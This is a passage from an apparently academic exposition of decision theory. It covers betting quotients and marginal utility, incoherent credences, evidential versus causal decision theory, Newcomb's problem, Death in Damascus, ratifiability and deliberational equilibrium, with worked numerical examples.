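The stake doesn't appear in the formula, so shrinking it further makes no difference. Suppose her utility is logarithmic, so that *u*′(*w*) is 1/*w*. Her credence in rain is 0.5, and she will have $50 if it rains and $100 if it doesn't. Her quotient is (0.5/50) / (0.5/50 + 0.5/100), or 2/3. It exceeds her credence because the bet pays out when she has less money. With a stake of $1, she would buy at up to 66.5 cents and sell at 66.8 cents or more. Her buying and selling prices are almost equal, but both are nearly 17 cents above the 50 cents that matches her credence.

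Her quotient for no rain is 1/3, and the two add up to 1. The same holds when there are more than two possibilities. Her price for each is her credence in it times the worth of a dollar there, divided by the sum of these products, so the prices are never negative and always add up to 1. Economists call them risk-neutral probabilities, and Nau and McCardle (1991) interpret them as products of probabilities and marginal utilities, a marginal utility being the worth of one more dollar. Nobody can make a Dutch book against the trader, but nobody can read her credence from her prices either. Here are three people with logarithmic utility and the same price for a small bet on rain:

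| Credence in rain | Wealth if it rains | Wealth if it does not | Betting quotient on rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $100 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | $100 | $50 | 2/3 |

Lottery tickets don't solve the problem. A $500 prize is worth more to the trader when she would otherwise have only $50, so she will give up about 57 tickets for a 100-ticket bet on rain. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012) shows that an expert's stated probabilities can depend on any other stake the expert has in the events. It examines lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules, which reward forecasters according to how well their stated probabilities fit what happens. One could ask only about events that don't affect the expert's fortune, but that excludes many events experts know about, and the bets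 alone don't reveal which ones to exclude.

How much this matters depends on what the prices are used for. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, finds that small money gambles reveal a person's probabilities only as distorted by her marginal utilities, but still contain enough information to find her best decision. For example, suppose the trader is offered a deal that pays her $3 if it rains and costs her $5 if it doesn't. By her credence, the deal has an expected loss of $1. At her prices, it is worth 2/3 × $3 − 1/3 × $5, or about 33 cents, and she is right to take it because it raises her expected utility. Only the product of credence and marginal utility matters for a small decision like this, but the Dutch book argument is meant to support a conclusion about credence itself.

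Making her wealth equal in both cases wouldn't isolate her credence. A dollar might still be worth twice as much to her in the rain, when she needs a taxi, and with credence 0.5 her quotient would again be 2/3. Representation theorems face the same problem, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane raised in 1990. Her preferences fit both a credence of 0.5 with dollars worth double in the rain and a credence of 2/3 with dollars worth the same in any weather. Savage's method yields a single credence because it assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. This assumption is a convention unless there is some reason to think it true of her. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On that view, there may be a fact about which credence she has, but her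 preferences among bets don't settle it.

### Incoherent credences with coherent prices

The formula for the trader's price also works if her credences in rain and no rain, *a* and *b*, don't add up to 1. When *a* and *b* replace *p* and 1 − *p*, the prices of the two bets still add up to a dollar. If utility is linear, *u*′ cancels and the quotient on rain is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Hedden derives this quotient from expected utility theory, and it explains why the woman with credences 0.6 and 0.6 pays only fifty cents for each bet and avoids the Dutch book.

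The Dutch book argument assumes here that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, a requirement Hedden calls Negation Coherence. One could defend the argument by defining credences as betting quotients, as de Finetti did. But Hedden sees no reason for one rule to connect beliefs to bets and another to connect them to everything else a person does.

Hedden also describes incoherent credences that no set of bets can exploit. Suppose exactly one of three possibilities is true. A man has credence 0.7 in the first and 0 in each of the others. He has credence 0.8 in "the first or the second" and in "the first or the third", 0 in "the second or the third", and 0.9 that one of the three is true. These credences violate additivity and the rule that certainties get credence 1. But he has positive credence in every proposition that is true in the first possibility, and zero credence in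 every proposition that is false in it. Any bet that would lose him money in the first possibility therefore looks bad to him, because he gives no weight to the cases in which it would win. A Dutch book has to lose him money in all three possibilities, so it would have to include a bet that loses in the first, and he would reject that bet.

Some incoherent people still face a sure loss. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, prove that a person who sets prices by Hedden's formula is safe exactly when three conditions hold. She has credence 0 in the contradiction, her credences in a proposition and its negation never have opposite signs, and the ratio *a*/(*a* + *b*) for a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of their ratios. In one of their examples, someone has credence 1/3 in each of three exclusive possibilities but only 1/2 in the disjunction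 of any two. The formula gives a quotient of 2/5 for each possibility, so she pays $1.20 for three $1 bets, of which exactly one wins. As they acknowledge, she might object that she weighs the possibilities one by one. Each bet then has one way to win and two ways to lose, all with credence 1/3, so her quotients are 1/3 each and she is safe.

Hedden concludes that defenders of the Dutch book argument can give it a role only if they accept Negation Coherence as a basic requirement of rationality, without further argument. He doubts they can show that violating it is impossible. An intuitionist in logic, who holds that a statement is true only if there is a proof of it, might deliberately give "*A* or not *A*" a credence below 1.

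One of Pettigrew's two replies to the objection is that a person *may* pay the price that matches her credence. This permissive reply gets some support from a case in which expected utility gives no single answer. A man has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but he also has credence 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, and 0.3 in each of the two kinds of dry weather. He must pay £4 for a £10 bet, either on rain or on no rain. If he considers only whether it rains, the bet on rain has an expected gain of £2 and the other has none. If he considers the four kinds of weather separately, the figures are reversed. Rationality can't require him to choose both bets, so Pettigrew suggests reading expected utility theory as telling people what they may do, which allows other choices to be permitted too. Hedden keeps expected utility as a requirement and faults the credences in such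 cases. I find Hedden's response more natural, since the man gets two answers only because his credences in the two kinds of rainy weather don't add up to his credence in rain.

Pettigrew's second reply, which doesn't rely on a Dutch book, is that Hedden's man can still prefer an option that is worse in every case, even though he avoids sure losses from bets. Suppose option A is worth 78 in the first possibility and 77 in the other two, while option B is worth 74 in the first two and 75 in the third. Pettigrew values each option by grouping the possibilities in which it is worth the same. The man's credences then give 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 for A and 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 for B, so he chooses B.

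The woman with credences 0.6 and 0.6 makes the same mistake. Suppose her credence that it will either rain or not is 1, and her utility is linear. She can choose either $1.10 whatever the weather, or $1.00 if it rains and $1.01 if it doesn't. She values the first option at $1.10 because it always pays the same. She values the second at 0.6 × $1.00 + 0.6 × $1.01, or about $1.21, so she takes it, although it leaves her at least nine cents worse off in every case.

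Pettigrew proves that a person's credences always favour the better of two such options exactly when they are coherent credences multiplied by some constant above 0 and no greater than 1. Someone whose credences are nine tenths of a coherent person's makes the same choices as that person, because all her expected utilities shrink by the same factor. To rule her out, Pettigrew brings back the fair-price rule, but only for bets on a proposition whose negation has credence 0. With credence 0.9 in a tautology, she would then sell a $1 bet on it for 90 cents and lose 10 cents. This step is less secure than the theorem, because if she only maximised expected utility, she would hold out for the full dollar.

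The second reply doesn't depend on the package principle, because it involves a single choice between two options, or on utility being linear in money, because it states the options in utility. It does depend on the rule for grouping possibilities. If the woman valued both options by the weather, the certain $1.10 would come to 0.6 × $1.10 + 0.6 × $1.10, or $1.32, and she would correctly choose it. Hedden holds that fine and coarse groupings should be equally legitimate. If he is right, her fault is that she values the same certain payment at $1.10 under one description and $1.32 under another, which is the inconsistency Ramsey originally objected to.

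## How should an act be valued when it changes the probabilities of its outcomes?

The repairs so far concern how much a dollar is worth to the bettor. They don't help with the other premise, that accepting a bet leaves the probability of the event unchanged. That premise was false for the woman who bet on finishing a marathon, and it is false for anyone who acts to make something more likely. We need a way to value such acts before we can say which of these bets a rational person would accept.

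Savage's theory values an act by listing the possible states of the world and averaging the act's results over them:

EU(A) = P(S₁) · u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) · u(A, S₂) + …

Here u(A, S) is the utility of doing A if S is the actual state. The probability of a state is the same for every act, so an act that has a better result than another in every state must have the higher expected utility. This is the dominance principle.

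Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 10, and passing raises it by 100. Her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't.

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 90 | −10 |
| Does not study | 100 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 10 whether she passes or fails, so the dominance principle favours not studying. But studying is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80 to her, and not studying only 0.3 × 100 = 30. The dominance argument leaves out the main benefit of studying, which is that it may turn a fail into a pass, because it compares only passing with passing and failing with failing. Changing the probability of passing in Savage's formula doesn't fix this. If the probability is *p* for both acts, studying comes to 100*p* − 10 and not studying to 100*p*, so not studying is still better by 10.

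Savage knew of this limitation, as *Decision Theory* notes, and required the states to be independent of the acts. The student can meet the requirement by choosing different states. If studying never makes anyone fail, there is a 0.3 chance that she would pass either way, a 0.6 chance that she would pass only if she studied, and a 0.1 chance that she would fail either way. Studying doesn't affect which of these is true. In the second state, studying is worth 90 and not studying is worth 0, so not studying no longer dominates. Savage's formula now gives 80 for studying and 30 for not studying.

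*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three ways a state can be independent of an act. The state is logically independent if every combination of act and state is possible, probabilistically independent if supposing the act doesn't change the state's probability, and causally independent if the act has no influence on the state. Passing is independent of studying only in the logical sense, which is not enough. The main dispute between the two leading theories of rational choice is whether to require probabilistic or causal independence.

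### Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), worried that people can't always find independent states. He let the probability of a state vary with the act instead:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) · u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) · u(A, S₂) + …

The conditional probability P(S | A) is the person's credence in S supposing she does A. It equals P(S and A) divided by P(A). For the student with the original table, the formula for an act's value gives 80 and 30. The formula agrees with Savage's if supposing the act doesn't change the probability of any state.

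Jeffrey's formula also works if the "states" are the possible outcomes. This is useful when someone must choose between £10 for certain and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads, and nobody will toss the coin unless she takes the gamble. Suitable states are hard to describe in advance, but the chance of each outcome if she gambles is easy to give.

V(A) measures how good it would be to learn that one will do A. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest V.

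### Influence and evidence

An act can be evidence for something it doesn't affect. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, the result is evidence that the next toss will too, but it doesn't affect that toss.

In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking and cancer were correlated because a genetic disposition caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who believes this. She values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. By Jeffrey's formula, the value of smoking is 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7 and the value of not smoking is −0.2 × 10 = −2, so she should give up a pleasure that she believes is harmless.

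In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) objected that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act. Someone who gives up smoking for this reason changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, shows where the two kinds of information enter Jeffrey's formula. Let K describe everything relevant that the act can't influence, such as whether the smoker has the gene, and let C describe what the act can influence. Then

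V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K, A) · u(A, K, C)

where the first sum is over the possibilities for K and the second over those for C. The term P(C | K, A) covers the act's influence, while P(K | A) covers what the act indicates about matters beyond the person's control. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces P(K | A) with the plain credence P(K). If u(A, K) is the average utility of doing A given K, the formula becomes

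U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

CDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest U. For the woman who believes the tobacco companies, the probability of cancer is now the same whether she smokes or not, so smoking is better by 1.

Stalnaker also considers a man who is unsure why smoking and cancer go together. Suppose he has the same utilities and conditional credences as the woman, but thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that the correlation is due entirely to a gene. Suppose also that smoking isn't evidence for either explanation. If he smokes, he raises his probability of cancer by 0.6 on the first explanation and by nothing on the second, which averages to 0.3. This added risk lowers his expected utility by 3, while smoking itself adds 1, so by CDT he shouldn't smoke. By EDT, the reduction is 6, because the whole correlation counts.

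Stalnaker's own formula uses the probability that an outcome *would* follow if the person did A. This works when there is a fact about what would follow, but perhaps there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is false both that the buyer would win and that she would lose, each has probability zero, and the formula values the bet at $0 instead of −$99.50. David Lewis avoided the problem by taking each K to specify what the *chances* would be if the person did each act. Lewis's formula and Stalnaker's agree when every act has a determinate outcome and a few further assumptions hold.

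Some defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that EDT doesn't tell the smoker to stop. If the gene works by causing a craving, she already knows whether she has the craving. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who don't, so her probability of cancer is the same either way and EDT also recommends smoking. Gallow accepts that this defence works in some cases but not all. People may not know their own desires, or how those desires lead to a choice. Someone may also choose without thinking, and so never gain the evidence that would have removed the correlation.

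### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A woman can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Someone has already predicted her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She is 99% confident that he predicted correctly, whichever she chooses.

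| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If her utility is linear in dollars, Jeffrey's formula gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

By EDT, she should take one box. For CDT, the prediction is part of K, because she can't influence it now. If *m* is her credence that the million is in the opaque box, then

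U(one box) = 1,000,000*m*

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000*m* + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *m* is. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* gives the definition of causal independence that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in their 1978 version of the theory. A state is causally independent of a choice between A and B if choosing one rather than the other would make no difference to whether the state holds. The contents of the opaque box meet this condition, so according to CDT the dominance argument that failed for the student is valid here.

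With these prizes, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The curve of her utility doesn't affect CDT's choice, because taking both boxes gives her more money in both columns and she always prefers more. It can affect EDT's choice, which also depends on how much she values a large chance of a million compared with the other gains, but she would have to care very little about money above $1,000 for that choice to change.

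### The case for each rule

The strongest argument for EDT is that people who follow it can expect to end up richer here. Those who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. If the woman's only aim is to have more money, it seems odd to recommend the choice that she expects to leave her with less. Lewis summed up this argument in the taunt "why ain'cha rich?", though he favoured taking both boxes.

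Causal decision theorists answer that the one-boxers are rich because of what the boxes already contained. They had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while most of those who took both boxes could choose only between nothing and $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to passengers in business class, who are richer than those in economy, although flying business class wouldn't make anyone rich. According to EDT, an agent should compare what she can expect if she turns out to be a one-boxer with what she can expect if she turns out to be a two-boxer. According to CDT, she should compare what each choice would get her from the boxes as they are.

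The best argument for CDT is that the woman already knows which choice would get her more. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted her to have as much money as possible would tell her to take both boxes, whether the opaque one was empty or contained the million. She knows this without hearing the advice. Ordinarily, expected utility is a substitute for knowledge we don't have, but here she knows what a fully informed person would do. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells think this kind of argument is better than the usual appeal to dominance. They hold that the dominance principle has counterexamples even when the states are causally independent of the acts, and they argue for taking both boxes from a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

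EDT can also make it worth paying to stay ignorant. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the woman what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so if she follows EDT she will take both boxes. Refusing to pay is therefore evidence that the box is empty, and leaves her with an expected $11,000. If she pays and then takes only the opaque box, she can expect $890,000. So according to EDT, she should pay to avoid information that could only help her choose. This is an uncomfortable result, though a defender of EDT may accept it because people who pay do end up richer.

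EDT has a theoretical advantage because it needs only credences and utilities. CDT also needs an account of influence, and philosophers disagree about what causation is. But this is a reason to prefer EDT only if the choices it recommends are otherwise acceptable. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and 21.3% accepted or leaned towards taking one. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

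### Values that depend on what one expects to do

Although CDT ignores what an act would indicate about K, its values still depend on how likely the person thinks she is to do each act. If she will choose either A or B, and her act credence in A is *q*, then the laws of probability give

P(K) = *q* · P(K | A) + (1 − *q*) · P(K | B)

When P(K | A) and P(K | B) differ, P(K) changes with *q*, and the value of each option can change too. In Newcomb's problem, let *q* be the woman's credence that she will take one box. Her credence that the million is there is 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*), or 0.01 + 0.98*q*. The value of taking one box is 10,000 + 980,000*q*, and the value of taking both is 11,000 + 980,000*q*.

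| Credence that she will take one box | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

CDT compares the two values within a row, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. Gallow points out that EDT compares values from different rows. It takes the value of one-boxing ($990,000) from the row where she is certain to take one box, and the value of two-boxing ($11,000) from the row where she is certain to take both.

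In other problems, the order changes with the act credences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice between a red, a green and a transparent box, again with a predictor who has already filled them:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Takes green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Takes transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

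If each prediction is equally likely, red is worth about £103.33 and the others £100, so a follower of CDT will lean towards red. But leaning towards red makes it more likely that the predictor foresaw red. Suppose the predictor is never wrong, so that her credence in each prediction equals her credence in the matching act. Let *r* be her act credence in red, with the rest split equally between the other two. Red is then worth 95 + 25*r* and green 85 + 45*r*. Once *r* exceeds one half, green is worth more than red, and she no longer has her reason for choosing red.

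The rule "maximise U" is therefore incomplete until we say which credences to use. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, argues that even the person's credences at the last moment of deliberation are out of date, because they omit the information the decision itself provides. One response is to require her to choose a self-ratifying option, meaning one that no alternative beats once she supposes she will choose it.

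Isaac Levi rejected this approach because he thought people who are deliberating can't have credences about what they will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out James Joyce's reply that they may have such credences, and that CDT doesn't strictly need them. A person could have a credence about the opaque box without basing it on a prediction of her choice. Levi's objection would be a bigger problem for EDT, because the usual definition of P(S | A) divides by the probability of the act.

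If people do have act credences, these affect ordinary betting prices too. Suppose a bookie offers the woman a bet that pays $1 if the million is in the opaque box, and neither the offer nor her reply tells her anything about the prediction. Her fair price is one cent if she has just taken both boxes and 99 cents if she has just taken one. Stalnaker noticed this but didn't think it gave her a reason to regret taking both, since by choosing differently she "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Before she chooses, her fair price is 0.01 + 0.98*q* dollars, which rises with *q*, her confidence that she will take one box, even though whether the box contains the money is already settled.

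## When is a decision self-ratifying?

The woman choosing among the red, green and transparent boxes loses her reason for taking red once she is confident that she will take it. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed to rule out such choices by requiring an option to be self-ratifying, or ratifiable, which means that no alternative is better on the supposition that one chooses it. Red and green fail this test. The transparent box passes because all three boxes are worth £100 if the predictor foresaw that choice.

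Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the test exact. As before, let each K describe everything relevant that the act can't influence. The value of an option B, on the supposition that one chooses A, is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(B, K)

A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. All of these utilities use the same credences in the K's, which come from supposing A. U(A | A) equals Jeffrey's V(A), but U(B | A) generally differs from V(B), which uses the credences one would have on choosing B.

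### Deciding on an act and performing it

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability because of Newcomb's problem. His original formula favours taking one box, which he had come to think was a mistake. He wanted to correct it without bringing causation into the theory, so he distinguished deciding to perform an act from performing it.

Jeffrey assesses a decision using the credences the agent thinks he would have "if he finally decided to perform that act". In Newcomb's problem, a woman can decide to take one box and then, at the last moment, take both. Suppose the predictor foresaw her decision, so that her decision provides all the evidence about the opaque box and what she actually does adds none. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whichever decision she has made, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable.

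This works only if the performance adds no evidence beyond the decision. Bas van Fraassen raised the difficulty with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two prisoners, one a clone of the other, must each choose whether to betray the other. The same difficulty can arise with the boxes if the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions. If the woman decides on one box but takes both by accident, he has probably left the opaque box empty. Given a decision to take one box, then, taking both is worth about $11,000 and taking one is worth $990,000, so one-boxing passes Jeffrey's test.

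Skyrms's formula avoids the problem by holding P(K | A) fixed while comparing the acts. But to use it, one must first say which facts the act can't influence, which is a judgment about causation. Skyrms points out that anyone who can make that judgment could simply apply CDT. Ratifiability therefore doesn't let Jeffrey do without causation. It is more useful as an addition to CDT.

There is also an argument that people who know themselves well will expect to choose ratifiable options. Suppose a woman will learn something before she chooses, and will then take the option with the highest U. She doesn't yet know what she will learn, but she knows which option she would take after each possible piece of news, and how she would break a tie. Let A be any option she might choose. A has the highest U after each piece of news that would lead her to it, so it also has the highest U supposing that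 one of those pieces of news arrives. That is the same as supposing that she chooses A, so A is ratifiable. Skyrms proves this and notes that the news could come from just sitting and thinking. In Newcomb's problem, a woman with this much self-knowledge is already certain that she will take both boxes. In a problem with no ratifiable option, nobody can have this much self-knowledge.

### Death in Damascus

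Gibbard and Harper gave the standard example of such a problem in 1978. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book already lists the city where he will wait, based on a prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Suppose that the prediction is 90% accurate whichever she chooses, that survival is worth 10 to her and death 0, and that the journey reduces her payoff by 1. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) uses the same payoffs.

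| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Goes to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

On the supposition that she stays, her credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.9, so

U(stay | stay) = 0.1 × 10 = 1

U(go | stay) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8

On the supposition that she goes, that credence is 0.1, so

U(go | go) = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0

U(stay | go) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

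Both options are self-frustrating. If she decides to stay, going looks better by 7, and if she decides to go, staying looks better by 9. Staying would be ratifiable if Death's accuracy were 55% or less.

Under EDT, she should stay and save the cost of the journey, because staying has an expected result of 1 and going has one of 0. Under *functional decision theory*, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* proposes as a rival to both CDT and EDT, a person asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Death's prediction in effect depends on that procedure, so she should again compare 1 with 0 and stay.

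In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz objects to the evidential answer in a similar case. As the traveller settles down to stay in Damascus, she is 90% confident that Death is there. She knows that her choice can't move him, and that a friend who had read the appointment book would probably tell her to leave. Schwarz admits that this won't persuade anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, since the same objection applies there. But anyone who accepts the objection in Newcomb's problem should accept it here too, and then a higher V isn't enough to make staying the answer.

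### A predictor who wants to help

A problem can also have several ratifiable options. Suppose a benevolent predictor, again 90% accurate, has put 10 in box A if he predicted that a woman would take A, or 6 in box B if he predicted that she would take B. The other box is empty.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 10 | 0 |
| Takes B | 0 | 6 |

If we suppose she takes A, A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B is worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If we suppose she takes B, B is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and A is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both choices are ratifiable, although she can expect 3.6 more from taking A.

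Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss what people *subjectively* ought to do, meaning what they ought to do given their beliefs. A hungry guest who doesn't know that the hors d'oeuvres are poisoned subjectively ought to eat them. CDT is one of several theories that imply what they call Decision Dependence, the claim that in some cases what a person subjectively ought to do depends on what she believes she will do. Under CDT, the traveller's belief that she will stay counts against staying, and the belief that one will take B counts in favour of taking B.

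Skyrms argues against the idea that EDT and CDT must agree by the time a person acts, using a similar example with a "nice demon" who is never wrong. The first act pays 1 and the second pays 2, but each pays only if the demon predicted it. The decision-maker starts out 90% confident that she will choose the first act. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout. If she becomes certain that she will choose the first act, CDT values them at 1 and 0, so the two theories still rank the acts in opposite orders.

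If she became less sure of the demon's accuracy as she deliberated, the theories might come to agree, but she would be open to a Dutch strategy. She began with credence 0 that the demon was wrong, so before she deliberates, a bettor can get from her, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the demon has made a mistake. Once her credence in a mistake is above zero, the bettor sells the bet back to her at its new fair price and keeps the money.

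When several options are ratifiable, the obvious advice to choose the one with the highest V, here A, is sensible for someone who hasn't settled on an option. But if a woman is already confident that she will take B, A is worth only about 1 by her credences, and following the advice would still mean taking A. She has a causal reason to follow the advice only if she first believes that she will follow it. Schwarz calls this kind of deliberation "look-and-leap" and notes that, unlike ordinary learning, it changes a person's beliefs without new evidence.

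### Deliberation in small steps

Someone who doesn't leap to a choice can reason her way to one gradually. In the model in Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), a person starts with some act credences and uses them to work out the probability of each K, and then the value U of each option. The value of the "status quo" is the average of these values, weighted by her act credences. She then becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose the options worth more than the status quo, and less confident that she will choose the others. This changes the probabilities of the K's, so she works out the values of the options again. She has reached a deliberational equilibrium when another round would change nothing.

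Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a simple rule for the adjustment, which works if all the values are positive:

new credence in A = old credence in A × U(A) / U(status quo)

Suppose the traveller starts with credence 0.9 that she will stay in Damascus. Her credence that Death is there is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so staying is worth 1.8 and going is worth 7.2. The status quo is worth 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 2.34. Her new credence that she will stay is 0.9 × 1.8/2.34, or about 0.69. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

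| Round | Credence that she will stay | U(stay) | U(go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 3.46 | 5.54 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 4.32 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 4.48 | 4.52 |
| Equilibrium | 0.5625 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

We can also find the equilibrium directly. If *s* is her credence that she will stay, her credence that Death is in Damascus is *d* = 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.1 + 0.8*s*. Staying is worth 10(1 − *d*) and going is worth 9*d* − (1 − *d*), or 10*d* − 1. These are equal when *d* = 0.55, so *s* = 0.5625 and both options are worth 4.5.

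Yet she can expect only 1 if she stays and 0 if she goes. Weighted by her act credences, that averages about 0.56, far below the 4.5 at which she values each option. Her calculation is correct. CDT values staying by what it would bring about given her present credence of 0.55 that Death is in Damascus, and that credence doesn't reflect the further evidence she will have once she stays. The value of an option in CDT therefore isn't a forecast of how well off the person will be if she takes it. Anyone who reads a causal decision theorist's prices as forecasts of her winnings has to allow for this.

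With the benevolent predictor, the box the woman chooses depends on how likely she initially thinks she is to take A. Let *a* be her credence that she will take A. Box A is then worth 10(0.1 + 0.8*a*) and box B is worth 6(0.9 − 0.8*a*). The two are equal when *a* is about 0.34, but this equilibrium is unstable, because any small shift in her credence towards one box makes that box worth more than the other. If she starts above 0.34, at 0.5 for example, she ends up certain that she will take A, but if she starts below it, at 0.2 for example, she ends up certain that she will take B, which is the worse box.

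Schwarz thinks this may be a weakness of the model, though he doesn't have strong intuitions about such cases. He also asks why finding that an option has the higher U should make a person only *slightly* more confident that she will choose it. If she is sure that she will act rationally, such a small adjustment needs explaining. Joyce regards the talk of successive stages as a "crutch" and thinks the equilibrium is what matters. That weakens the worry about the size of the steps, but if there are several equilibria, something still has to determine which one she reaches.

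EDT can use deliberation too. In a version of the tickle defence, Simon Huttegger lets a person's conditional credences change as she deliberates, arguing that the better she knows her own beliefs and desires, the less evidence her act gives her about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT who deliberates like this ends up taking both boxes, however quickly the correlation fades. Khan shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to Death in Damascus, where the result can depend on how the credences move. At 90% accuracy, the traveller's credence that Death is in Aleppo starts at 0.1 if she stays and 0.9 if she goes. If the two credences approach each other at the same rate, they meet at 0.5 and she becomes certain that she will stay. She then thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, which is hard to reconcile with his 90% accuracy. Huttegger accepts that some correlation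 may remain if a predictor knows more about how a person decides than she does, and Death seems to be such a predictor.

### What to do at equilibrium

The traveller finishes deliberating still unsure which city she will be in. Joyce thinks she should want no further guidance. He holds that decision theory "evaluates states of mind, not actions", and that people should act on their values only when these take account of all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, including evidence about what they are inclined to do. At equilibrium the traveller meets this condition, and since both options are then worth the same, she may choose either.

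But if both options are worth the same, it is puzzling that she is more confident that she will choose one than the other. Joyce compares her to a player in Robert Aumann's account of game theory. When one player mixes two moves, Aumann takes the probabilities to be the *other* player's credences about what the first will do, so the first player doesn't have to toss a coin. The traveller has no human opponent, so Joyce interprets her credence of 0.5625 as the strength of her motives for staying. She believes that people with her motives stay 56% of the time, though she need not believe the same of herself. Arntzenius, who adopted deliberational equilibrium in 2008, also took a mixed decision to consist in having certain credences about one's acts.

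Schwarz instead thinks that the traveller should remain undecided. Whichever city she decided on, she would think the other one better, so neither decision is rational. But she will be in one city or the other tomorrow, whether she decides or not. Joyce's view at least allows her to pick a city without being irrational. Joyce accepts that she will regret her choice as soon as she has made it. He rejects the principle that it is never rational to choose what you know you will regret, because in problems like this one a person will regret every act.

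### Tossing a coin

In game theory, a player can usually reach an equilibrium by letting chance decide between her moves. The traveller might do the same by performing a *mixed act*, such as tossing a fair coin and staying in Damascus if it lands heads. If Death can't foresee how the coin will land, she has an even chance of surviving wherever he waits. She pays for the journey half the time, so her expected result is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, much better than the 1 she can expect if she simply stays.

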